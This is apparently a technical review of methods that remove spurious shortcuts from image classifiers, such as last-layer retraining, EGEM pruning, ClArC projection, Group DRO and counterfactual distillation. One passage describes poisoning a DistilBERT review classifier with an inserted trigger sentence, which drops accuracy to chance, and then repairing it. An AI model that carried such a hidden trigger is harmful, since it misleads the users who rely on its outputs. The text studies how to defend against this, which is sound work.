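LaBonte and others (2023) found that retraining the last layer on held-out images could raise worst-group accuracy even when those images had the same imbalance as the training images. This seemed to show that the balanced set was unnecessary. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated the reason for the improvement.

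Their first hypothesis involved *neural collapse*, in which long training makes the internal features of all training images in a class nearly identical. The largest group would dominate these shared features and bias the final layer. The features of held-out images would stay varied, so a layer fitted on them could find a fairer boundary, the one with the widest margin between the classes.

The evidence did not support this. Variation within classes did not approach zero on any of the four datasets (two image, two text), even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The new last layer was still far from the widest-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps. A group's margin was also a poor predictor of its accuracy, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and 0.5 on CelebA.

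Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of minority to majority images from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the last layer, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, the network with ordinary training also learned from the held-out images. Last-layer retraining clearly improved on ordinary training only when its images were better balanced than the original ones. There was no significant gain when the two sets were equally balanced.

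A last layer fitted at a given ratio also performed much like a whole network trained at that ratio. The correlation between the two averaged more than 0.9 on Waterbirds but ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 on CelebA, depending on the ratio. A small Swin Transformer gave similar results to the ResNet-50, so the explanation is not specific to convolutional networks.

This accounts for most of the earlier gains. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, where half of the birds are on the "wrong" background, compared with 5% in the training set. On CelebA, the original network was trained with a class-balancing method that lowers worst-group accuracy, which left more room for improvement.

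Balancing the labels can partly balance the groups. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images. If a developer discards images of dark-haired people until both hair colors are equally common, that share rises to 2.9%.

Automatic feature reweighting, another 2023 method, retrains the last layer without any record of which images contain the spurious feature. It weights each held-out image in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gives to the correct label. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 35 times as much as one with p = 0.99. Images where the spurious feature suggests the wrong label tend to have a low p, so they get more weight, but the held-out set must contain some of them.

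### What an artifact-free set leaves out

Hill and colleagues did not test artifact-free sets, but their explanation implies that last-layer retraining loses its main advantage when the set has no images with the artifact.

On the skin images, for example, the new layer could misclassify every patched lesion without any increase in its training error.

A new last layer at least starts without the old weights, which helps more if clean images don't use the same features as the artifact. The earlier experiments fit this explanation. Ridge worked on the altered digits but did not fully correct the response to skin patches. When Lubana and colleagues retrained last layers on images without boxes, the predictions still followed the box about half of the time.

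The Waterbirds results show a similar difference for whole networks. Networks trained on birds against grey had a worst-group accuracy of 75.2% on ordinary images, compared with 73.8% for networks trained with the spurious correlation and 91.9% for those trained on balanced backgrounds. Some of the gap between grey and balanced backgrounds may be because the networks trained on grey were unfamiliar with backgrounds of any kind. Even so, removing the background worked much less well than showing each background with both types of bird.

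### Skin patches after reweighting

Worst-group accuracy can rise even if reweighting has not removed the shortcut. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied Deep Feature Reweighting to the two-label skin images and reported accuracy for each group.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
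| Malignant without patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The lowest accuracy rose from 64.4% to 77.7%, but the lowest group is now a different one, benign lesions without a patch.

Much of this change may be unrelated to the patches. Before the correction, the network was almost equally accurate on malignant lesions with and without a patch, so there is little sign that the pasted patches misled it. The original training set had about 7.5 benign images for every malignant one, while the refinement set had equal numbers. Retraining on equal numbers makes a network more likely to predict "malignant", which raises accuracy on malignant lesions and lowers it on benign ones.

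Retraining may also have created a new shortcut. After retraining, patched lesions were easier to classify than unpatched ones, by 18 points for benign lesions and 13 for malignant ones. The patches on benign lesions were real, but the researchers had pasted the patches on malignant lesions, including those in the refinement set, so the new layer may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. Differences between the lesions could also explain part of the gap.

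The researchers found evidence of a remaining shortcut in heatmaps. In some benign images, the patch still contributed to the corrected network's output, though less than the lesion did, even with 96% of the new layer's weights set to zero. Some of the remaining neurons responded only to the lesion. Others responded to the lesion in images without a patch, but to the patch in images that had one.

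These individual examples don't measure how often the problem occurs. The researchers warn that the heatmaps may be inaccurate and that the findings may not extend to other datasets.

### When core and spurious features share neurons

A last layer can sometimes separate features that share neurons. Let c be the signal from the core feature and s the signal from the spurious one. If one neuron outputs c + s and another outputs s, the last layer can subtract the second from the first and recover c. If c + s is the only output that contains either signal, no choice of weights can separate them. A neuron that outputs c on clean images but s on patched ones doesn't help on patched images either, because its output there carries no information about the lesion.

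In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) studied how far such mixing can be undone on Waterbirds. They used fixed features from an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 that had not been trained on Waterbirds. A new last layer fitted on the imbalanced training images reached 60.2% accuracy in the worst group.

The first approach was to discard neurons based on how strongly each one depended on pixels inside the outline of the bird and on pixels outside it. Keeping only the 100 neurons that depended most on the bird raised worst-group accuracy to 67.7%.

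They then trained a linear transformation to split the features into three parts. The first had to predict the type of bird, the second had to predict the background, and the third held whatever else was needed to reconstruct the original features. The training weighted all four groups equally and penalized statistical dependence between the first two parts. A classifier that used only the bird part reached 78.7%, or 81.7% when that part was reduced to its 20 main directions. A classifier fitted on the original features of balanced images reached 82.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points.

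Individual neurons were therefore often mixed, but a linear transformation could undo most of the mixing. A linear transformation followed by a linear classifier is also a linear classifier, so a single last layer could have used their combined weights. On balance, this supports last-layer retraining, as long as balanced images are available to find those weights.

The 82.9% that Darbinyan and colleagues call an upper bound applies only to their way of fitting the classifier, which did not penalize large weights. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% with the same kind of features, such a penalty and about 500 balanced images.

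The degree of mixing also depends on the network. With DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, discarding neurons did not help, but the linear transformation still did. So even when no individual neuron is responsible for a shortcut, retraining the last layer may still remove it.

### More than one shortcut

A dataset balanced for one spurious feature may be badly unbalanced for another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this problem. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture has two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each feature matches the type of car in 95% of the training images.

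Only 0.25% of the images of each car type, or ten of the 4,000 city car images, have both a mismatched background and a mismatched object. A fully balanced set needs the same number of images from each of the eight combinations of car, background and object, so a developer could use only ten from each.

If the developer balances only the background, the object still predicts the correct label 95% of the time, so a new last layer can lower its training loss by relying on the object. Li and colleagues report that many existing correction methods reduce the use of one shortcut but increase the use of another.

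Removing one shortcut does not have to increase reliance on the other. In UrbanCars, the background and the object are independent given the type of car. For an ideal probabilistic classifier, the object therefore provides log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9 units of evidence, whether or not the background is informative. A real network, however, may rely mainly on the background at first and start using the object only when the background is no longer informative.

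Li and colleagues also found several naturally occurring shortcuts in ImageNet, where classifiers use texture, backgrounds and the carton watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4%.

A ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures, which should make it rely less on texture, gave mixed results. The watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard network, but the validation set has only 50 carton images, so the difference is six images. The watermark lowered overall accuracy by 17.3 points for this network and 26.7 for the standard one. It is hard to tell from these figures whether weakening the texture shortcut strengthened the watermark shortcut.

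Worst-group accuracy can hide such a trade-off if the groups are defined by only one of the features. Li and colleagues therefore measure the drop in accuracy on UrbanCars separately for images with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both.

### Where shortcuts arise in the network

Replacing the final layer always removes a shortcut that exists only in that layer. In an October 2025 study, however, Tsoy and Konstantinov found no single layer that accounts for a shortcut. They also measured how much of the damage a good final layer can repair.

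They divided each network into six blocks, the first and last of which were single layers. They then compared a network trained on balanced images with one trained on images in which a spurious feature nearly always matched the label. For a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error on balanced test images was 2.1% for the first network and 18.2% for the second, so the shortcut added 16.1 points of error.

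To locate this damage, Tsoy and Konstantinov trained two kinds of hybrid network. In the first, the early blocks learned from the spurious images and the later blocks from balanced ones. Any extra error that remains measures *forgetting*, the early blocks' loss of the core feature. In the second, the early blocks learned from balanced images and the later blocks from spurious ones. The resulting fall in error measures *encoding*, the early blocks' role in making the spurious feature available to later blocks.

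The table shows each block's percentage share of the damage in ResNet-18, found by adding one block at a time. A small negative number means adding the block slightly reduced the measured effect.

| Measure and dataset | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 with watermark | 2.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 | 45.6 | 15.7 | 0.1 |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
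| Encoding, CelebA | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 with watermark | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 76.1 |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
| Forgetting, CelebA | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

The final layer's forgetting figure is also the share of the damage repaired by training that layer on balanced images. On Waterbirds, repairing 67.0% of the damage would reduce the error from 18.2% to about 7.4%, still well above 2.1%. Across all four network designs and three datasets, training the final layer on balanced images repaired 67% to 88% of the damage. Also training the block before it on balanced images raised this to 92% to 99%.

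Kirichenko and colleagues, by contrast, did worse when they retrained the last block, probably because they had less data. They used only a small validation set, while Tsoy and Konstantinov trained the later blocks on a balanced version of the whole training set. Retraining the last layer alone is the safer choice with a few hundred balanced images, but with many thousands it is worth retraining the last block too.

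The blocks' contributions also overlap. When only one block of a network learned from balanced images, the error on the watermark task fell by at most 76.4% of the damage, for a block of ConvNeXt-T, a recent convolutional design. For the vision transformer DeiT-Ti, the separate reductions for its six blocks add up to about 151% of the damage, because correcting any one of several blocks can interrupt the same shortcut.

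Where a network encodes a spurious feature depends on the type of feature. In ResNet-18, most of the watermark was encoded before the last block, while almost two-thirds of the encoding of gender in CelebA happened within it. The skin patch in Linhardt and colleagues' experiment was also easiest to detect in early layers, so many later neurons may have mixed its signal with useful signals before it reaches the last layer.

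Some biases are hard to change by retraining only the last layer. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50 follows the shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by fitting a new last layer on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. Training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% with the whole network retrained.

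Correcting the earlier layers also protects the model better if someone later trains another final layer on biased images. In the ResNet-18 hybrids whose earlier blocks were all trained on balanced images, a final layer trained on the spurious images brought back less than 1% of the damage on the watermark task and on Waterbirds, and about 6% on CelebA. If only the last layer was retrained, a developer who later replaces it needs another balanced set.

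## Can a feature that nobody has noticed be pruned away?

A user can weaken a shortcut without knowing that it exists, by reducing the network's response to every feature it does not use on the clean images. But this pruning also removes useful features that are rare or missing in those images.

Explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), which Linhardt and colleagues compared with fine-tuning, is designed to make a network less sensitive overall to changes in its input while preserving the explanations that the user has accepted on the clean images. "Exposure" is their word for how strongly the network would respond to such changes, including ones that never occur in the available images.

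### From accepted explanations to a scaling rule

An explanation divides the network's output score among its units, much as a heatmap divides it among pixels. Write R(x, θ) for the explanation of image x in a network with weights θ, and θ₀ for the original weights. EGEM looks for weights that minimize

E[‖R(x, θ) − R(x, θ₀)‖² + Ω(θ)],

where E is the average over the clean images. The first term keeps the explanations close to the original ones, and Ω penalizes exposure.

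Minimizing this directly is impractical for a deep network, so Linhardt and colleagues simplify it by treating one layer at a time. Suppose a unit passes its activation a to a unit in the next layer through a weight w, and let d measure how strongly the output responds to that next unit. Several common heatmap methods give this connection a contribution of a × w × d, or a close variant that leads to the same rule. The researchers also hold d fixed, although it would really change along with the weights. The objective for one connection is then

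E[(awd − aw₀d)² + λ(wd)²],

where w₀ is the original weight and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is a quadratic function of w, with its minimum at

w = w₀ · E[a²d²] / (E[a²d²] + λE[d²]).

If a and d are statistically independent, E[a²d²] equals E[a²]E[d²], and E[d²] cancels. The original weight is then multiplied by

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ).

Independence is a doubtful assumption in ReLU networks, where d is zero whenever the next unit is inactive. A strongly active unit with a positive weight tends to activate the next unit, so a and d tend to rise together, and the simplified rule then prunes the connection more strongly than the exact rule would.

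Because c depends only on the unit that sends the signal, EGEM can leave the weights unchanged and multiply the unit's activation by c. In a convolutional layer, it adds up a channel's activations across the image to compute c, then scales the whole channel by c. Adding up the activations is another approximation, which is exact only if the filter moves one position at a time and the image has no edges.

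The formula no longer includes the explanations. They matter only for choosing which images to accept, and the researchers did not check the explanations in the main comparison.

### What happens to a silent unit

Take λ = 0.1 and a network that recognizes horses. The table shows how much of their signal three of its units would keep.

| Unit responds to | Mean squared activation on clean images | Signal kept |
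|---|---|---|
| Horse shape | 0.9 | 90% |
| Horse lying down | 0.01 | 9% |
| Copyright tag | 0.001 | 1% |

If the tag used to add 6 to the score for "horse", it now adds about 0.06. EGEM shrinks the unit's signal because the unit is inactive, whereas fine-tuning leaves an inactive unit in place because it gets no gradient.

The middle row shows a unit that belongs to a core feature but loses 91% of its signal. It outputs 1 only for the one clean image in a hundred that shows a horse lying down, so its mean squared activation is 0.01. Lowering λ to 0.001 would let this unit keep 91% of its signal, but the tag unit would then keep 50%. No choice of λ can prune the tag unit without also pruning every unit with an equally low mean squared activation on the clean images. If the refinement set contained no horses lying down, EGEM would prune this unit more heavily than the tag unit.

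### When one unit responds to two things

EGEM works best when the units that respond to the artifact respond to nothing else. A unit that responds to both horses and tags is active on clean images, so EGEM preserves most of its signal, including its response to the tag.

PCA-EGEM scales combinations of units instead. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the units' activations vary together on the clean images. PCA-EGEM measures how far an image's activations lie from their average along each direction, multiplies that distance by the direction's c, and converts the result back into activations. The formula for c is the same as before, except that the variance along the direction replaces E[a²].

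Suppose two units output 1 for a horse and 0 for a car, and half of the clean images show horses. A tag adds 2 to the output of the second unit only. The weights from the two units to the "horse" score are 1 and 3, so the tag originally adds 6 to that score.

With λ = 0.1, EGEM scales both units by 0.83, and the tag still adds 5. PCA-EGEM treats the tag's effect as the sum of two changes. One raises both units by 1, which also happens when a horse appears, so PCA-EGEM keeps 83% of it. The other lowers the first unit by 1 and raises the second by 1. This change never occurs on the clean images, so PCA-EGEM removes it completely, and the tag then adds about 3.3. PCA therefore helps, but it can't remove the part of an artifact's signal that coincides with a normal signal.

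Linhardt and colleagues tested four artifacts on digits: the three pixels, blur, a color shift and the removal of the lower part of the digit. PCA-EGEM worked against all four, but EGEM worked only against the pixels. The original network lost the most accuracy from the pixels and the removal, which both affect a limited area of the image.

To find out why EGEM succeeded only with the pixels, the researchers measured how the activations for 100 images of the digit 8 changed when they added each artifact. They divided the square root of the sum of squared changes by the sum of absolute changes. This ratio is 1 if only one unit changes and 0.1 if a hundred units change equally. It was highest for artifacts confined to one area, which supports the view that EGEM works only on artifacts that have a few units of their own. This doesn't fully explain the results, because removing the lower part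 of a digit is also a local change, and EGEM did badly there.

PCA is also a fairly crude way to separate signals, because it finds directions with a lot of variation, which need not correspond to meaningful features. Linhardt and colleagues suggest trying methods that use explanations to find more meaningful directions. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes one such method, which isolated a group of directions that responded to a watermark of Chinese characters. The strength of this response distinguished images where the network relied on the watermark from other images, with an AUC of 0.909. But groups of directions that seemed to carry a shortcut also contained some valid evidence, especially evidence against a class, so removing such a group would also affect legitimate decisions.

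### How hard to prune

Linhardt and colleagues let the user set how strongly to prune with a single number, α. The target for a layer's average scaling factor falls evenly from 1 in the first pruned layer to α in the last. With five layers and α = 0.2, the targets are 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A search then finds a λ for each layer that meets its target. This schedule prunes the early layers least, which is a disadvantage for artifacts, like the skin patch, that are easiest to detect in those layers.

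The researchers try 14 values of α between 1 and 0.00001 and choose the smallest one that keeps held-out clean accuracy within a fixed margin, which they call *slack*. The smallest α is the strongest setting, so this is the same rule they use to choose the number of fine-tuning passes. With 280 held-out images, a slack of 5% allows 14 mistakes.

With no slack, the rule tends to choose very little pruning, and with too much slack, it removes features the task needs. In most experiments, increasing the slack first narrowed the gap between clean and poisoned accuracy or left it small, and then lowered both accuracies. The best amount of slack varied between tasks. On the altered digits, PCA-EGEM could have removed the shortcut without losing accuracy at 0% slack, but at 5% slack it lost about 4% accuracy on both clean and poisoned images.

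A user who doesn't know the artifact can't find the best slack value, because measuring poisoned accuracy requires knowing the artifact. Linhardt and colleagues recommend a slack of 1% to 5%, possibly at the lower end for small refinement sets. They based this range on tasks where they knew the artifact, so it may be a poor guide for other kinds of shortcut.

A slack of 5% also worked well in a test on text. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews. When they added it to every test review, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, no better than guessing. After they applied PCA-EGEM with 2,000 reviews, accuracy was 90.1% on ordinary reviews and 88.8% on reviews with the sentence. However, a sentence repeated word for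 word is a simple artifact, and natural shortcuts in text vary much more.

### Hair color and hidden hair

In all the experiments so far, the researchers had chosen the artifact in advance. In a study of CelebA portraits, Linhardt and colleagues instead pruned a network and then looked at what had changed. The network had learned to recognize blond hair with 93% accuracy.

They simulated a careful user by accepting an image only if the network classified it correctly and at least 75% of the heatmap fell where they expected hair to be. They used 200 such images of blond people and 200 of others, with 5% slack.

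The heatmaps showed that the original network treated shirt and suit collars as evidence against blond hair. Collars had much less influence after PCA-EGEM. To check this, the researchers covered the bottom of the test images with a picture of a wall and ran the original network again. It then recognized more of the blond people in several of the groups that PCA-EGEM had helped, including men and people with neckties, which supports the idea that collars had caused errors.

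They also measured *recall*, the share of blond people the network labels as blond, in groups defined by CelebA's 40 recorded attributes. Recall rose substantially in groups where it had been low, such as men and people with goatees or neckties. It fell very little in most groups where it had been high, and it hardly changed over the whole test set.

The exceptions were people wearing hats and people in blurry photographs, whose recall fell considerably. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that when hair was hard to see, the original network relied on weaker clues that often accompany blond hair, such as lipstick or heavy makeup. Images with obscured hair were probably rare in the refinement set, so PCA-EGEM pruned these clues. Selecting images by their heatmaps probably made this worse, because an image where the network relied mainly on lipstick would fail the test and be left out of the set.

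In many groups, *precision* fell as recall rose, meaning that a smaller share of the people labeled blond really were blond. Removing evidence against blond hair makes the network more likely to label people blond, which can raise recall even if the network doesn't distinguish hair colors any better. The change may be worthwhile for someone who wants to find as many blond people as possible, but the extra false alarms may matter more for other uses.

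### The cost for rare cases

Lipstick is a spurious feature for hair color, but EGEM would treat a rare core feature the same way. A clinic's refinement set might contain no examples of a rare form of melanoma. The units that detect it would be just as inactive as those that respond to colored patches, and EGEM would prune both.

Clean accuracy does little to reveal this. With a slack of 5%, the network can fail on every member of a group that makes up 5% of the held-out images, provided it makes no other mistakes. A group that is absent from those images can't affect the choice of α.

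Research on pruning to save memory and computation has found similar problems. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which compressed networks matched the original's overall accuracy but did worse on underrepresented or complex classes. Those studies used different pruning rules from EGEM, so the size of the effect may differ.

Linhardt and colleagues suggest keeping the original network and monitoring how its predictions differ from the pruned network's after deployment. A disagreement doesn't show which network is right, since either a watermark or a rare disease could cause it. But an expert could check the short list of images on which the networks disagree, and might find the artifact there.

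### Pruning with more information

More recent methods partly avoid this drawback by using information that EGEM's user doesn't have. Bias-invariant subnetwork extraction (BISE), proposed by De Moura Matos and colleagues, learns which units to keep without changing the weights. It uses the original training images and counts those in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label more heavily. It also penalizes units that help a second classifier identify the spurious feature.

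BISE normally needs a record of the spurious feature for each image. When there is none, De Moura Matos and colleagues train a second network for one pass through the data and use its predictions instead. Networks tend to learn shortcuts first, so the images this network gets wrong are probably counterexamples to the shortcut. On CelebA hair color, this raised accuracy on an unbiased test set from 76.5% to 87.5%. However, 87.5% is the average of the three best runs, which used an unbiased validation set to select the units. Without that set, accuracy was 85.1%. This version can correct a shortcut that nobody has noticed, but only if the user has the training data.

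BISE is less effective when the training data contain very few counterexamples. In one experiment, each class of CIFAR-10 usually appeared with its own type of image corruption, such as one kind of noise. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images. The fine-tuning in the last column used the same biased training images, again with more weight on the counterexamples.

| Training images with the usual corruption | Original | After BISE | After BISE and fine-tuning |
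|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 98% | 33.4% | 42.8% | 50.5% |
| 99% | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
| 99.5% | 22.0% | 21.9% | 34.2% |

At 99% and above, pruning alone brought no improvement, so the gains in the last two rows depended on the fine-tuning. De Moura Matos and colleagues note that BISE can succeed only if the original network contains a subnetwork that works without the shortcut.

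The tests on colored digits also show that how the units are chosen matters. The original network scored 88.9%, and BISE reached 96.1%. Without the extra weight on counterexamples, BISE reached only 91.1%. Removing the filters with the smallest weights, a common way to compress networks, never improved on the original.

*Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) does nearly the opposite of EGEM. Given at most ten examples of a new task, the method removes some of the neurons that contribute most to the model's answers, using accuracy on the same examples to set the layer and the number of neurons. This makes sense if the examples activate a shortcut that leads to wrong answers. If the examples are free of the artifact, the most active units are more likely to carry the core features, and the shortcut is among the less active ones.

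### Pruning foundation models

A *foundation model* is a large pretrained network that developers adapt to many tasks, so a shortcut in it can affect all of them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in networks pretrained without class labels. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025). Two of the researchers, Klaus-Robert Müller and Grégoire Montavon, also worked on EGEM.

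The researchers used heatmaps that show which parts of two images make a network treat them as similar. The heatmaps showed that CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because both had a text logo in the corner. The researchers then trained a classifier on CLIP's features to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original test images to 80.5% when they inserted a logo into each one.

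To correct this, they removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy was then 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% with the logo. Unlike EGEM, this method requires someone to find the problem first, but it can target the units responsible instead of all units with low activity. It also corrects the foundation model itself, so developers don't have to repeat the work for each new task. However, it would probably hurt performance on tasks that involve reading signs or labels, and the experiment covered only trucks.

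Kauffmann and colleagues found a potentially more serious case in PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. A classifier built on it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays was 88.6% accurate, but on images from one of the two data sources it wrongly flagged 40% of the people without the disease. The heatmaps highlighted text annotations on the X-rays. The researchers reported no pruning results for this model, so it is uncertain whether removing its response to text would help.

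Their other correction changes the input. They studied a simple method that finds manufacturing defects by comparing each new picture with pictures of intact products. The method relied partly on very fine detail that has little to do with defects. When the researchers switched to a better way of resizing the pictures, much of that detail disappeared. The share of defects that the method missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring every picture beforehand removed the dependence on fine detail. With the blur, the F1 score was 0.94 with the old resizing method and 0.93 with the new one.

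Other researchers target units smaller than whole channels. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) uses a second network to split CLIP's activations into many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. The method suppresses the features that are more active, on average, in images with the spurious feature than in images without it. One setting lets accuracy on other groups fall by up to 4% to improve accuracy on the worst group, much like EGEM's slack. But here the user can measure both the loss and the gain, because the images are labeled for the spurious feature.

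*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses even less data to find the feature to switch off. For each of seven ImageNet classes with known spurious features, such as graffiti for "freight car", the researchers traced how a vision transformer classified a single image and identified an internal feature that encoded the shortcut. Switching off that feature reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut across other images of the class, with very little loss of overall accuracy.

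## What can be done once the spurious feature is known?

A user who can show examples of the spurious feature can remove its signal from the network or penalize the network for responding to it, instead of pruning everything that the clean images leave unused. If every image is labeled for the feature, training can focus on the images where relying on the feature gives the wrong answer. The missing counterexamples can also be generated, but this requires someone who can recognize the core feature.

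### Projecting the direction out

*Projective class artifact compensation* (P-ClArC) comes from Anders and colleagues. It assumes that an artifact shifts the activations in some layer in about the same direction in every image. To find this direction, the user takes images of a single class, some with the artifact and some without, and subtracts one average activation from the other:

u = mean(a with artifact) − mean(a without artifact).

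With images from several classes, the difference would also include whatever distinguishes the classes. Dividing u by its length gives a unit vector v. An extra step in the network then replaces each activation a with

h(a) = a − v(v·a) + v(v·z),

where z is the average activation without the artifact. Every image now has the same component along v as a typical clean image.

The two-input classifier has a weight of 1 for the horse shape and 3 for the tag. A tagged car has activations (−1, 1) and a score of 2, so the classifier labels it a horse. If v is (0, 1) and z is (1, 0), the projection changes the car's activations to (−1, 0). The score falls to −1, and the classifier labels it a car.

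If the estimated direction is wrong, the projection can cause new errors. Suppose the few tagged horses also happen to show the horse more clearly, so v is estimated as (0.6, 0.8). The projection then moves an untagged car from (−1, 0) to (−0.28, 0.96) and raises its score from −1 to 2.6. The classifier, which was right about this car before, now classifies it as a horse. Even an accurate direction causes damage if it overlaps with a core feature, or if the spurious feature is valid evidence for another class, because the projection applies to every image. According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Class Artifact Compensation*, a later variant, Reactive ClArC, applies the projection only under certain conditions to limit such damage.

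P-ClArC is fast. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, finding the artifact's direction usually took seconds, and fine-tuning the layers after the projection took a minute or two. The layers before the projection have to stay frozen, or the direction may change. If only one class had the artifact in training, the method may need no fine-tuning. Choosing the layer is the hard part. For hair color in CelebA, the best position for the projection was after layer 4 in one version of the dataset and after layer 6 in another.

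### Penalizing sensitivity to the direction

RR-ClArC, where RR stands for "right reason", uses the same direction but changes the network's weights instead of inserting a step. It fine-tunes the network with the loss

L = L_class + λ(v · ∇ₐ[m · f(a)])².

Here L_class is the ordinary classification loss, f(a) is the class scores that the later layers compute from the activations a, and m gives each class a weight. The squared term measures how quickly the scores change as the activations move along v. Setting a class's entry in m to zero exempts that class from this term, whereas P-ClArC cannot exempt individual classes.

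The penalty provides the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning lacks when it uses only clean images. In the two-input classifier, the penalty on the tag's weight is λ × 3², and its derivative is 6λ whether or not the picture has a tag. With λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers the weight from 3 to 2.4.

In a deep network, the artifact can still have an effect even when the penalty is zero. The gradient describes the response to a tiny shift in the activations, but a watermark causes a large shift, which may activate ReLU units that were inactive.

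RR-ClArC needs the same labeled examples as P-ClArC but more computation. Delzer and Bender found that each pass through the data took 10% to 100% longer than in ordinary training, and some runs needed more than 200 passes. They also had to search for λ between 0.1 and 10 million. Small changes in the settings could change accuracy drastically, and settings that worked on one dataset could fail on another.

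### Raising the weight of the worst group

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization) does not look for a direction. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images, while Group DRO minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss over images with one combination of label and spurious feature. Training on only the worst group at each step would be unstable, so the algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues gives every group a weight q_g. It repeatedly updates

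q_g ← q_g · exp(ηL_g),

rescales these weights to add up to 1, and adjusts the network to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses. The setting η controls how fast the weights move. Suppose four groups start with equal weights, one has a constant loss of 2 and the others stay at 0.1. With η = 0.01, the worst group holds 69% of the total weight after 100 steps.

Models also tend to do worse on new images from small groups than their training loss on those groups suggests. The algorithm can allow for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a tunable constant. The amount added for a group of 8 images is then seven times the amount added for a group of 392.

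Group DRO needs a label for the spurious feature in every training and validation image. It typically fails when a large network memorizes the few counterexamples. All the group losses are then close to zero, so training hardly changes the network, which may still rely on the spurious feature in new images. Strong weight decay and early stopping make memorization less likely, but they help less if the network memorized the images before the correction began. Delzer and Bender often needed several hundred passes over the training data, and sometimes more than a thousand, although no run on their small datasets took over two hours.

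### Generating counterexamples

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates images that the training set lacks. It uses *counterfactuals*, images edited with a small, realistic change that flips the classifier's answer. If a classifier relies on gender to recognize blond hair, an image generator may change its answer for a blond woman to "not blond" by darkening her hair, or by making her face look male and leaving the hair blond.

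A teacher, either a person or another model, checks whether the core feature has changed. If the hair is still blond, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training set with the label "blond". This picture belongs to the rarest group, blond men. If the hair is now dark, CFKD discards the picture, because dark-haired women are already common. The classifier then trains further on the enlarged set. The original version of the method, in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), also kept the pictures in which the hair had changed and gave them the new label.

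CFKD needs no labels for the spurious feature, and the teacher does not have to know in advance what that feature is. It can work even when a group is completely empty, which leaves Group DRO with nothing to reweight. But it needs a good image generator and a reliable teacher, and it used the most resources of any method in Delzer and Bender's comparison. They generated four counterfactuals for every training and validation image, or about 4,000 for a set of 1,000. The method fails if the edits do not isolate a meaningful feature or the teacher cannot judge them. CFKD did not improve results on one set of tumor images, and the researchers could not work out what was wrong with the counterfactuals.

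### The April 2026 comparison

Delzer and Bender tested these four methods and Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits the last layer on a balanced set. They used five datasets, each with two classes:

- *Squares* consists of artificial pictures of a dark or bright square. The spurious feature is the brightness of the background.
- *CelebA smiling* has a watermark on every portrait, and the spurious feature is how opaque it is.
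- *CelebA hair color* again has gender as the spurious feature.
- *Camelyon17* shows tissue with or without breast cancer. The spurious feature is the hospital, which is visible as a color cast.
- *Follicles* shows ovarian follicles from rats at two stages of growth. The spurious feature is their size.

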